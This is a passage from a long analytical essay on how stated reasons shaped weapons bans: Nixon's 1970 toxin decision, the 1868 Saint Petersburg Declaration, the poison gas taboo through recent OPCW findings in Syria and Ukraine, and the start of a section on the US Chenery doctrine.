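|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can start an epidemic | Yes | No | No | No |
| Its production requires living organisms | Yes | Yes | No | No |
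| It causes what people call disease | Yes | Often | Sometimes | No |

If the reason for renouncing biological weapons was that they could cause epidemics, the Joint Chiefs could keep their toxins. If the reason was how the weapons were produced, Kissinger's middle option follows, and if it was that they cause disease, the Washington Post's view follows. Nixon's statement mentioned only epidemics. The model therefore explains why the review was necessary and why sensible people could defend each option as consistent with the November decision.

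The model does not explain why the broadest reading won. Outsiders widened the old reason by picking a different feature that germ weapons also had, and the President went along with them, although the model did not require him to.

The critics' reading had some merit. The stocks the Pentagon prepared to destroy included 220 pounds of anthrax, as Wampler records, and anthrax rarely spreads between people. So Nixon had already given up a weapon that was unlikely to start an epidemic, and "disease" describes what he banned in November better than "epidemics" does. But "disease" does not neatly cover everything he banned in February. Shellfish poison, which McRae thought might make a better strategic weapon than nerve gas, paralyses its victims and has little in common with typhoid.

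A more practical argument for banning all toxins also applies to shellfish poison. A synthetic toxin is identical to a natural one, so a country could grow toxins from bacteria and claim to have synthesised them. Kissinger listed this among the drawbacks of his own preferred option. A ban on all toxins was easier to explain and harder to evade, which made it a good focal point regardless of what Nixon had said in November.

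The officials also treated consistency more as one factor to weigh, alongside military value and the treaty talks, than as a limit on what they could decide. Appearing inconsistent was a disadvantage even if no real inconsistency existed. One could add "would look like backsliding" to the list of factors against toxins, but whether it applies depends on what newspapers and foreign governments think, which the model does not cover.

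Under the model, Kissinger's fear seems logically groundless. Nerve gas does not cause disease in the ordinary sense, and unlike toxins, it was already held in a large stockpile that the military considered a deterrent. Nixon could therefore give up toxins and keep nerve gas without contradiction. Kissinger's fear had more basis politically. By July 1972 Laird was warning that international talks would produce growing pressure for bans on chemical stockpiles and research, and he proposed a ban on production to deflect it. The State Department later went further when Rush, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of State*, supported an early declaration that the United States would stop producing chemical weapons, whether or not others did.

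If giving up toxins set a precedent for giving up nerve gas, it was a weak one. Laird explained his change of position by budgets, public attitudes and the spread of chemical weapons to other countries, and did not mention toxins. Mauroni blames Congress and others for continuing to treat chemical and biological weapons as one subject, which they had done before anybody renounced toxins. Ronald Reagan later persuaded Congress to restart production of chemical weapons, and George H. W. Bush cancelled the programme in anticipation of a global treaty.

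### Public opinion and the arms talks

A rival explanation is that Nixon responded to pressure and his earlier words made little difference. Criticism of the programmes was already strong because of Vietnam. Nixon wanted the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, which covers germs as well as gas, and he had promised to support the British draft treaty. Kissinger advised him that a total ban on toxins would help with both and be popular with the public. The United States also had so little toxin in stock that it would be giving up almost nothing.

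Diplomacy explains much of the toxin decision, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the November decision. Nixon could be accused of embracing botulism after renouncing typhoid only because he had renounced biological weapons in November. Diplomacy also explains why he rejected the Joint Chiefs' option better than it explains why he rejected Kissinger's. According to Kissinger, the middle option required no change to the British draft and removed a basis for charges of inconsistency, yet Nixon went further. Diplomacy may explain part of this, since the British were willing to consider covering toxins explicitly and a total ban would have spared American diplomats an awkward argument.

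Tear gas and herbicides are a useful comparison with toxins because they faced much the same critics and negotiations. Nixon refused to give them up and insisted that the Protocol did not cover them. Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, later told President Gerald Ford that only four countries agreed with this reading. Pressure alone was therefore not enough to win a concession. But American forces were using both in Vietnam and had no use for toxins, which could explain the different outcomes even if precedent had no effect. Kissinger nevertheless advised Ford to make some concessions, partly because refusing would waste the political credit from the earlier initiatives.

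The November decision probably influenced the February one. The best evidence is that officials named it as an obstacle in secret papers. They were constrained by the decision's reputation and the public's idea of its purpose, rather than by its recorded wording, which would have allowed toxins. The case is also an easy test of precedent, because the same president made both decisions less than three months apart and gave up very little in the second.

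### The treaty and the Soviet programme

In 1972 the United States joined more than 100 other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty bans toxin weapons whatever the toxins' origin or method of production, as Nixon's February 1970 decision had done for the United States. If he had kept synthetic toxins, American negotiators would have had a reason to resist that wording.

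The US government soon dismantled much of what it would have needed to reverse the decision. The Pentagon planned to cut its annual spending on biological research from about $20 million to $10 million, and Pine Bluff's biological weapons plant became a centre for toxicology research. After that, path dependence and precedent both favoured restraint, and it is difficult to say how much each contributed. The exception for defensive research continued to cause trouble. In 2001, as Wampler notes, journalists reported a Pentagon plan to engineer a potentially deadlier anthrax, and some officials worried that such work might violate the treaty.

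The Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nixon's officials knew that compliance would be hard to check. When Kissinger asked the Review Group whether the other side could tell defensive research from the full programme, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy said not without fairly full inspection. Nixon had assured the public that American intelligence would keep watch, but the CIA's director had planned to tell the National Security Council that intelligence on Soviet capabilities and intentions was "very limited". Later negotiators tried to add inspections, but the administration of George W. Bush rejected their draft in 2001. It doubted that inspectors could verify compliance and feared that inspections would put defensive research and commercial secrets at risk.

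The Soviet Union signed the Convention but secretly kept making biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk, in the deadliest accident of any Cold War germ weapons programme. Meselson had argued in 1970 that a convincing American renunciation would deprive weapons advocates abroad of their usual argument, that the other side was doing it, but this prediction failed in the Soviet case.

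One possible reason is that the Soviets did not believe the United States had given up its weapons, and a unilateral renunciation can serve as an example only to countries that believe it. The CIA had kept a small store of toxins and germs, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's orders, and a Senate committee exposed it in 1975. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union had already worked on biological weapons for decades, so the revelations can't have started the programme, but they may have confirmed suspicions or supplied an excuse.

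Meselson now makes a more modest case for unverified treaties, which he credits to a former Soviet negotiator. When a committee is about to approve a banned weapon, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out. Soviet leaders hid their programme and denied that it existed, rather than claiming that the treaty allowed it or that the reasons for the treaty no longer applied. Presumably they expected an open breach to harm them, but not enough to make them stop.

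## How the 1868 ban on explosive bullets became a general principle

Nixon had to interpret a reason he himself had given less than three months earlier, but a stated reason can also guide governments that had no part in the decision, even a century and a half later. The Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned small explosive projectiles on the grounds that soldiers should not suffer uselessly. Armies began to disregard much of the ban in the First World War, but the reason behind it is now a basic rule of the laws of war, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice applied it to nuclear weapons.

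### The bullet and the conference

In 1863 the Russian military invented a rifle bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, so that a marksman could blow up an ammunition wagon. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles*, a page on a Swedish legal site, an 1867 version also exploded on contact with soft material, including the human body. The Russian government did not want to use such a bullet or let any other country benefit from it. Tsar Alexander II proposed an international ban, and delegates from sixteen states met in St Petersburg in the autumn of 1868.

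Russia would have accepted a partial ban that let its soldiers keep firing explosive bullets at wagons. But soldiers could hardly be careful about their targets in the middle of a battle, so the delegates agreed on a complete ban on explosive or incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes. The smallest artillery shell of the time weighed that much, so the ban did not affect artillery.

Prussia wanted the conference to consider other weapons too. As Trobec (2026) recounts in *Old Laws, New Bullets*, Britain and France resisted. Britain had the smallest army of the great powers and relied on technology to make up for it. Its diplomats argued that it would be unwise to regulate future weapons because nobody could foresee what they would be. The delegates left general limits out of the binding text and put a general principle in the preamble, the opening part of a treaty, which states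 the treaty's reasons but not its obligations.

The preamble to the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, states that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve this. It concludes that weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond that object, and that using them is therefore contrary to the laws of humanity.

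An ordinary bullet already disables the man it hits, so making it explode only worsens his injuries, whereas an exploding shell may disable several men at once. The same argument would apply to a weapon of any kind or weight that injures a soldier more than is needed to put him out of the fight.

In the final clause, the parties reserved the right to reach a new understanding whenever somebody drafted a precise proposal in view of "future improvements which science may effect in the armament of troops". They would do so to maintain "the principles which they have established". This committed them to very little, since nobody had to make a proposal or agree to one. But the clause described the reasons in the preamble as established principles, and new inventions as occasions for applying them.

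Some writers have dismissed the preamble as decoration. *The 1868 St Petersburg Declaration on Explosive Projectiles* (Kolb and Milanov, 2018) quotes a description of it as an "ornamental introductory piece". Some delegates may have seen it that way, which would help explain why states that had refused a general rule were willing to sign a preamble that gave the reason for the ban in general terms.

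### What practice did to the ban

The ban itself began to narrow in the First World War, when armies introduced exploding anti-aircraft bullets. Lighter grenades and exploding bullets for use against equipment followed. In *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) report that no one objected to these developments, and conclude that they changed the law. In their view, the ban now covers only shooting people with bullets that explode inside the body.

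In *Customary International Humanitarian Law*, Henckaerts (2007) explains that whether a practice changes a rule or breaks it depends on how other states react. If they generally accept the practice, it supports a rule that permits it. Practices they generally condemn, such as attacks on civilians, remain violations however often they happen. By that test, other governments' silence about these weapons narrowed the 1868 ban. That silence is ambiguous evidence, though, because governments that stocked the same ammunition had little reason to complain.

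The part of the ban that survived is close to what the preamble would have justified. A round that brings down an aircraft or wrecks a truck does something an ordinary bullet can't, so any suffering it causes is not useless in the preamble's sense. Tom Ruys, a legal scholar whose work Trobec discusses, thinks custom now mostly restricts explosive bullets meant for a single enemy, which is what the delegates had objected to. The match isn't exact, because airmen also fired explosive rounds at people, and states came to accept that too.

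A less flattering explanation is that armies kept every explosive round they found useful and gave up one they could do without. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the preamble condemns only useless suffering, so a government that followed it faithfully would have kept nearly the same weapons as one that followed its own interests.

Lawyers still dispute the rest. The US government accepts that bullets designed to explode in the body are illegal, but it has objected that the ICRC's wording could also cover bullets that might explode there without being designed to.

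### From a preamble to a basic rule

Other texts had meanwhile adopted the preamble's reasoning. In 1874 Russia convened a conference in Brussels to draft a code for war on land. Meyrowitz shows in *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* that the draft turned the 1868 principle into a separate prohibition on arms "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering". Sweden also applied the reasoning to another weapon, proposing to extend the ban on explosive bullets to soft lead ones, which tend to expand in flesh. The proposal failed because of the expense. The Prussian delegate replied that most continental armies used soft lead and that replacing it would cost too much.

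The Brussels draft never came into force, but the Hague Regulations of 1899 repeated the prohibition in Article 23(e) and made it binding law. The same conference adopted a declaration banning expanding bullets, often called dumdums. That declaration cites the 1868 Declaration in its preamble, as do the conference's declarations on gas and on explosives dropped from balloons.

In 1977 Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, made the principle a "basic rule" in Article 35(2) and extended it from weapons to methods of warfare. It also changed the principle's English wording. The French text of the Hague Regulations forbade *maux superflus*, which Meyrowitz takes to include needless deaths and damage as well as pain. English versions had translated this as "unnecessary suffering", which lost the 1868 preamble's objection to weapons that make death inevitable.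 The Protocol's "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" recovers most of the French meaning.

The Protocol also created a procedure for applying the principle to new weapons. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state judges its own weapons, but this duty goes further than the 1868 declaration, in which the parties only reserved the right to discuss future inventions.

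### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

In December 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. No treaty at the time banned their use completely, so the Court had to reason from general rules. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), it identified two "cardinal principles" of humanitarian law. One protects civilians, and the other prohibits causing unnecessary suffering to combatants, so states may not use "weapons causing them such harm or uselessly aggravating their suffering".

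The last few words nearly repeat the 1868 preamble, and the Court named the Declaration as one of the foundations of the laws of war. It also held that principles older than nuclear weapons could apply to them.

The United States, Britain and France had maintained that the new rules in Additional Protocol I did not cover nuclear weapons. The Court did not have to settle that question, because the ban on unnecessary suffering was already customary law before the Protocol existed. States could not exempt nuclear weapons from that ban, even though they could exclude them from the Protocol's new rules.

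The judges split seven to seven on the finding that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, and it passed only on the president's casting vote. They could not say whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, when its own survival was threatened. Nuclear states cite this very situation to justify deterrence. The opinion was also advisory, so it did not bind those states.

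The question was still open in July 2026, when the European Leadership Network's *Thirty years later, the ICJ’s advisory opinion on nuclear weapons still matters* assessed the opinion. Many states without nuclear weapons had used it to argue for disarmament, and it supported the humanitarian case for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Some supporters of that treaty think it is helping to close the gap the Court left. But nuclear states and their allies had come to rely more on deterrence. The Court had also held that threatening to use a weapon is unlawful if using it would be, and leaders of nuclear states were making nuclear threats anyway.

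### Military motives

The historian Scott Keefer argues in *'Explosive Missals'* (*War in History*, 2014) that the 1868 and 1899 negotiations were mainly about military advantage. His best evidence for 1868 is that the ban was reciprocal. It applied only in wars between parties, and it lapsed if an outside state joined the fighting. Britain let its delegate sign only after confirming this and that the ban would not apply in Central Asia. Keefer argues that governments would have had no reason to make the ban reciprocal if they had really thought the bullets caused pointless injuries. The Geneva Convention of 1864, on wounded soldiers, had no explicit reciprocity requirement.

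In 1899 Britain opposed the ban on expanding bullets. Its delegate, Major General John Ardagh, said that troops in colonial wars needed them because smaller bullets did not stop a determined attacker. But the ban, like the one of 1868, would apply only in wars between its signatories, so Britain could have accepted it and still used the bullets in its colonies. Keefer concludes that Britain wanted them for European wars and hid this. A memorandum by Ardagh supports that conclusion. In it he admitted that he would have accepted the restriction but for doubts about whether the standard British bullet was adequate for "civilized warfare".

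That is convincing about Britain but less so about the other signatories, since a government can find a weapon cruel and still refuse to give it up while its enemies keep it. Yet a government that reasons this way admits that the weapon has some military use, which the 1868 preamble denied. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, finds both ethical objections and military interests behind the 1899 ban, which seems fairer than crediting either motive alone.

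The signatories' motives probably matter little to the Declaration's later force. The legal scholar Emily Crawford, whom Trobec cites with approval, accepts that self-interest drove them but denies that this weakens the Declaration today. One reason to agree with her is that later governments adopted the principle again in 1899, 1907 and 1977, for their own reasons. Another is that people had stopped reading the Declaration as a narrow bargain long before historians examined it. By 1898 members of the British Parliament were treating it as evidence of a general rule that also condemned expanding bullets, although their government had insisted on reciprocity.

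The motives matter more for predicting whether a similar declaration would work again, because states' willingness to ban a bullet they could spare does not show that they would give up one they needed.

### How much so general a principle forbids

A sceptic could say that the principle has lasted because it restricts so little. In Horty's reason model, the 1868 Declaration gives useless suffering priority over any reason in favour of a weapon. But officials can apply that priority only after deciding that the suffering is useless, which requires weighing it against the military benefit. In 1963 a Japanese court considering the atomic bombings cited the 1868 ban as an example of this balance between military necessity and humanity, in a passage quoted in the encyclopaedia entry *St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868*. On that reasoning, a weapon with terrible effects may still be lawful if its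 military benefit is great enough.

Lawyers disagree sharply about whether the XM25, a shoulder-fired American weapon, is legal. Its 25-millimetre rounds explode at a set distance to hit people sheltering behind walls, and the US Army sent five of the weapons to Afghanistan in 2010. Fry (2013), in *The XM25 Individual Semi-Automatic Airburst Weapon System and International Law*, concludes that it is illegal because the rounds are light, will foreseeably explode inside people in some circumstances, and will probably cause superfluous injury. He grants that the last point depends on how much military need one sees for the weapon. Ruys points out that states have long used explosive rounds that go off without hitting anyone, such as grenades, and nobody has objected.

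Delegates at The Hague had argued about this problem in 1899. The Americans wanted to ban all bullets that caused excessive injury, since inventors would easily get around a precise description. Others replied that a general ban would be even easier to break because nobody could define "excessive". The delegates adopted the precise version, though Ardagh privately expected that an ingenious inventor could follow its wording and still produce a sufficiently severe wound.

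The principle has had more effect as an argument for specific bans than as a ban itself. In 1980, for example, states prohibited weapons designed to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Meyrowitz traces this rule to the principle. Such fragments make a wound harder to treat without making the soldier easier to disable, so they are an unusually clear case of useless suffering.

Expanding bullets were a harder case, because some officers thought they worked. Britain refused to sign the ban in 1899 but accepted it in 1907. In a memorandum that year, which Keefer quotes, Sir Edmond Elles wrote that the government had had to abolish its dumdum and Mark IV bullets "in consequence of the Declaration", even though it had not signed. He attributed this to public opinion. The army still worried about meeting an enemy whose bullets had more stopping power, so it was giving up bullets it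 thought might be useful. Elles was referring to the 1899 declaration on expanding bullets, but the delegates who argued for that declaration had relied on the standard set in 1868.

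## How the ban on poison gas survived being broken

The 1868 ban on explosive bullets narrowed as armies disregarded it. The ban on poison gas expanded, even though armies broke it far more openly in the First World War. In 1899 it covered only one kind of shell, and only in wars between the states that had signed it. Since 1997 a treaty with almost universal membership has forbidden its parties even to own chemical weapons.

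### A ban on a weapon nobody had

Signatories of the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, made at the 1899 Hague conference, agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". They recorded almost no reason for the ban beyond citing the 1868 declaration. Like that declaration, the ban stopped applying in a war once a state outside the agreement joined the fighting. Any party could leave with a year's written notice.

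The political scientists Price and Tannenwald point out in *Norms and Deterrence* that nobody had yet developed a gas shell, and that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. Even so, two states refused to sign (Jean Pascal Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, The Trench, 2025). Some people doubted that industrial gases would be any less humane than other weapons. But gas had begun to acquire a stigma before any army had used it. The United States rejected the ban, and one of its delegates noticed that others were inclined to "attach odium" to his country's position (quoted in Price, *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, 1995).

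In April 1915 German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the enemy trenches. *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*, from nonproliferation-elearning.eu, notes that this got round the declaration because a cylinder is not a projectile. The words "sole object" left another gap, since a shell that also scattered splinters arguably had two objects. Besides relying on the wording, Germany argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with howitzers, which challenged the reason for having a ban.

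The other major powers soon used gas too. Under its own terms, the declaration stopped binding anyone in April 1917 at the latest, when the United States, which had never accepted it, entered the war.

### How drafters reused the old wording

In Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles (1919), the victors treated the 1899 ban as still in force. They forbade Germany to make or import poison gas on the grounds that its use was already prohibited. They kept their own gas programmes, so they probably meant to restrain only Germany. But the reason they gave applied to everybody, and The Trench reports that within a couple of years many delegates to the League of Nations thought the prohibition covered League members as well. Schauer's account of giving reasons predicts this effect.

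At a conference of five naval powers in Washington in 1921–22, a committee of experts recommended legalising gas against military targets and banning it only against cities, because it thought nobody could control the production of chemicals that industry also needed. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, instead pushed through a complete ban on using gas, though he would have settled for less if strongly opposed. Price and Tannenwald think the other delegates agreed because they believed they were only repeating old rules, and because they could still prepare for gas warfare. Article 5 of the resulting treaty stated that civilised opinion had "justly condemned" gas and that treaties already prohibited it. The treaty never came into force because France refused to ratify it over its rules on submarines.

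The wording of Article 5 survived anyway. In May 1925 delegates from 44 countries met in Geneva to regulate the arms trade, and an American senator, Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. He justified it by repeating the article's opening almost word for word. The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) explains that his proposal failed because the chemicals were in everyday industrial use and countries without a chemical industry would have been unable to buy what their neighbours could make.

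The delegates turned to a ban on use, but they had no mandate to write new laws of war. The Swiss delegate argued that they did not need one because they only had to affirm a principle already accepted in law. Most of the countries present, he said, had already joined the 1907 Hague Convention, which prohibited poison and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, or had signed post-war treaties against gas. The Geneva Protocol, which the delegates signed on 17 June, took its core from Article 5.

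This was a doubtful description of the law in 1925, since the drafters were still creating the prohibition they cited. While discussing exports, the delegates had concluded that there was no global ban. Governments had also continued to use gas. Britain had used it against Bolshevik forces in 1919, and Spain was using it against Berber rebels in Morocco while the conference met.

The Protocol did not forbid making or storing gas, and most states joined with a reservation that it would stop binding them towards any country that broke it. In practice they had promised only not to use gas first. But as governments kept recommitting themselves to the Protocol after violations, it gradually became customary law that also bound states that had never signed.

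The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans developing, making and stockpiling chemical weapons as well as using them. In its preamble the parties reaffirmed their obligations under the Protocol. The treaty also bans riot-control agents as a method of warfare, which ended the exemption that Michael Stewart had claimed for CS in 1970. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), certified in July 2023 that the eight countries with declared stocks had destroyed them, more than 72,000 tonnes in total.

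The 1925 Protocol remained useful even after the 1993 Convention. When governments made the use of gas a war crime in the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court, they took the wording from the Protocol rather than the Convention. According to nonproliferation-elearning.eu, some countries wanted to avoid any mention of nuclear weapons, and the Protocol's wording was easier to agree on.

### Price's argument from accident

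Price calls his history a genealogy, Nietzsche's term for tracing a moral idea to origins that its present supporters may not recognise. He argues that horror alone does not explain the taboo on gas, since other weapons are horrible too. Delegates had singled out gas in 1899, almost casually, so later diplomats could present each new ban as a reaffirmation. The tradition of banning gas eventually became a reason to ban it, and people forgot how the tradition had begun.

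The American Legion's *The World's Red Line* observes that any use of gas in the First World War, even against soldiers, caused controversy, whereas other weapons provoked special revulsion only when armies used them against civilians, the wounded or the shipwrecked. The article attributes this difference largely to the 1899 declaration.

A second accident came after the war, when British and American chemical manufacturers who wanted tariffs and gas warfare departments trying to avoid closure exaggerated what gas could do to a city. Their campaign frightened the public into supporting a ban. Price and Tannenwald consider gas unusually easy to defend against for a new offensive weapon of the period.

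Restraint in the Second World War later became a precedent. At a US Senate hearing on Iraq in 1990, somebody remarked that chemical weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them. The remark referred to the battlefield, since the Nazis murdered prisoners with gas on an enormous scale. Price notes that nobody in the room knew why Hitler had refrained, which illustrates how a past decision can still influence people after they have forgotten the reasons for it.

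Price and Tannenwald believe that without the 1899 declaration, governments between the wars would probably not have agreed to ban gas. This can't be tested directly, but other bans of the period allow a rough comparison. The Hague conference also prohibited dropping explosives from balloons, for five years, and the 1922 Washington treaty restricted submarines as well as gas. Neither prevented the bombing of cities or the sinking of merchant ships in the Second World War. Singling out a weapon early was therefore not enough to make a ban hold. The gas ban had been reaffirmed more often, but armies may also have found gas easier to do without than bombers or submarines.

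### Rival accounts of the Second World War

The most common explanation for the near absence of gas from Second World War battlefields is deterrence. Each side warned the other that it would reply in kind, a threat already written into the reservations to the Protocol. Deterrence also fits the main exceptions. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan used it in China, and neither victim could retaliate.

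Deterrence explains the Pacific war less well. According to Price and Tannenwald, the United States did not use gas against Japan, even though Japan posed no threat of retaliation with gas and the weapon would have been enormously effective against soldiers in caves and tunnels. They add that no such threat existed in several later wars either, including Korea and Algeria. Governments also firebombed each other's cities despite the risk of retaliation in kind. Price and Tannenwald argue that they feared retaliation with gas so much more because decades of diplomacy had marked its use as a threshold. On this view, deterrence did operate, but partly because of the ban.

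A second explanation is that gas was a poor weapon. It depended on the wind, burdened supply lines and lost much of its effect against troops with masks. This may well explain why few generals pressed for it. But armed forces had often assessed gas favourably, and The Trench states that the share of independent countries with an offensive gas programme was at its highest on the eve of the war. Governments don't usually pay for weapons they think are useless, though some may have wanted gas only as insurance.

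In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, argues that each armed service prepares for the kind of war it believes in, and that gas did not suit how most of them planned to fight. This explains why armed forces were badly prepared to use gas even in countries that had programmes for it, which is hard to explain with the other accounts.

But the ban itself could have caused that lack of preparation. Price cites a German account, published after the war by the US Army's Chemical Corps, that attributes the low priority of gas in Germany partly to legal restraints. German officials had an obvious motive to emphasise their respect for law after 1945, so the account is weak evidence by itself. Legro does not dismiss the ban altogether. To test Legro's explanation against Price's, historians would need to find officers who wanted gas in their war plans and lost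 the argument on legal grounds, or officers who ignored gas without considering the law.

The Pacific case also supports the taboo less than it first appears to. In 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan 2013) argues that a taboo can lose its hold on individuals when it conflicts with another norm, and uses Marshall as its example. President Roosevelt, who had firmly opposed gas, had died that April. The Pacific case is the best evidence against deterrence, but it might have become evidence against the taboo too if the war had lasted into 1946.

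Deterrence is the most plausible explanation for restraint in Europe, where both sides had gas, while the ban and the attitudes around it do more to explain American restraint until 1945. Legro's account helps explain both cases, because an army that had not trained with gas had less to gain by using it first.

### Denying, justifying and redefining

Governments' responses to accusations are a different kind of evidence. In 1915 Germany defended gas openly. The American senator David Reed also defended it when the Senate considered the Geneva Protocol, arguing that it was kinder to blind an enemy for an hour than to riddle him with shrapnel. In the 1930s Italy argued that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation, rather than defending gas itself. Its argument drew on an old idea that the rules of war protected only certain countries.

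Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s and admitted it only in the last year of the war. Even then its leaders said they supported the general prohibition and had acted in self-defence. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans in July 1988 that they saw the matter differently because they lived "on a civilized continent".

| Accused government | Its public position | Effect on the ban |
|---|---|---|
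| Germany, 1915 | Gas is no crueller than artillery | Disputes its reason |
| Italy, 1935–36 | Ethiopia is not a civilised nation | Narrows whom it protects |
| United States, Vietnam | Tear gas and defoliants are not chemical warfare | Narrows what it covers |
| Iraq, 1980s | Denial, then self-defence | Claims an exception |
| Syria, from 2013 | Denial | Leaves it intact |
| Russia, 2024–26 | Denial and counter-accusation | Leaves it intact |

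In Syria, United Nations inspectors confirmed in 2013 that rockets had carried sarin, a nerve agent, into the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility, joined the Convention and surrendered the stockpile it declared. OPCW investigators later attributed several sarin and chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces. In March 2026, Ukraine welcomed the fifth report from the OPCW team that identifies perpetrators, which covered an attack at Kafr Zeita (Ukraine, 2026).

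Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reported that after Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW and the interim authorities found weapons that his government had never declared. By September the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first destroyed since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Jeles (2026), in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*, reported that Syria handed over a large set of records the following month. The certificate of July 2023 had covered only declared stocks.

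The Ukrainian cases concern CS tear gas. The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Banned Gas Found in Ukraine Samples* (2024) reported the first OPCW confirmation, from a grenade and a soil sample. The OPCW (2025) announced a second in February. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples* covered a third, based on seven samples, including drone remains. None of the findings established who had used the gas.

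In November 2026 Ukraine circulated an investigation, carried out with OPCW help, that blamed Russian troops for a tear gas incident in September 2024. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) described the investigation as the first to link the gas to the Russian military. The evidence includes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel of a grenade falling on Ukrainian soldiers. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents, 3,000 of which left troops needing medical attention.

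Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said the report rested on a fabricated post (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). He also accused Ukraine's backers of concealing Ukraine's own use of toxic agents, the state agency RIA Novosti reported (*Спонсоры Киева пытаются скрыть преступления, заявил постпред России в ОЗХО*, 2026). Russia has asked the OPCW to send experts under the Convention's provision for technical assistance, according to Sputnik, another state agency (*莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况*, 2026). However, the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* cites a Russian battalion commander who claimed in May 2023 to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers.

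Tarabrin did not use Stewart's argument that CS is too mild to count, and hardly could have, because the Convention names riot-control agents explicitly. This more precise wording removed an excuse for using the gas but apparently did not end its use.

Price values denial as evidence. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, he said that by refusing to admit using gas, the Iraqis contributed to the idea that its use is aberrant. But denial is easy, and governments also deny many ordinary crimes. Like the Soviet denials about germ weapons, a denial suggests that a government fears a penalty but doesn't show whether it feels bound by the ban. If Ukraine's count is even roughly right, an army can use tear gas routinely while its government denies it. Denial is therefore better evidence that the ban is still the accepted standard than that it restrains anyone.

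The response of other governments may matter more, as it did for explosive bullets. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) carried a Reuters report that officials from 34 countries and the European Union had called for an immediate end to the use of tear gas on the battlefield in Ukraine. Those countries make up less than a fifth of the OPCW's 193 members. The same week, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the organisation's Executive Council, but 46 members voted for it, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). If most governments stay silent about tear gas while still condemning sarin, the ban may in practice shrink to cover only lethal agents.

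## How courts hold governments to the reasons they recorded

Governments accused of using gas have answered mainly to their critics and other governments. In some legal systems, though, a court can cancel a decision because it does not fit the reasons officials recorded. American courts cancel government agencies' decisions on this ground. In 2018, the European Union's highest court used a reason from 1990 to decide how the law should treat gene-edited plants.

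### Judging an agency on the reasons it gave

American courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The rule comes from a dispute over stock that the managers of a utility holding company bought while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, refused to treat their shares like everyone else's, and said it was only applying principles the courts had already laid down. Ballotpedia's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* recounts that the Supreme Court rejected the order in 1943, by five votes to three, because no such precedents existed. The Commission might have been able to justify the same order by finding that investors needed the protection. But in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp*, the majority held that it could not uphold the order on that basis,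 because the Commission had made no such finding.

The Commission reconsidered, refused again and gave reasons of its own. This time the Court upheld the refusal, in Justice Murphy's 1947 opinion in *SEC v. Chenery Corp*. The *Chenery* rule therefore limits the reasons that can support an agency's decision but does not necessarily change the result.

Courts are more lenient with Congress and lower courts than with agencies. Stack (2007) points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may affirm a judgment even when the lower court's reasoning was faulty. He argues that distrust of agency lawyers does not fully explain the stricter rule for agencies. One plausible explanation is that agencies use power delegated by Congress, and a stated reason lets judges check whether they are using it for the purpose Congress intended.

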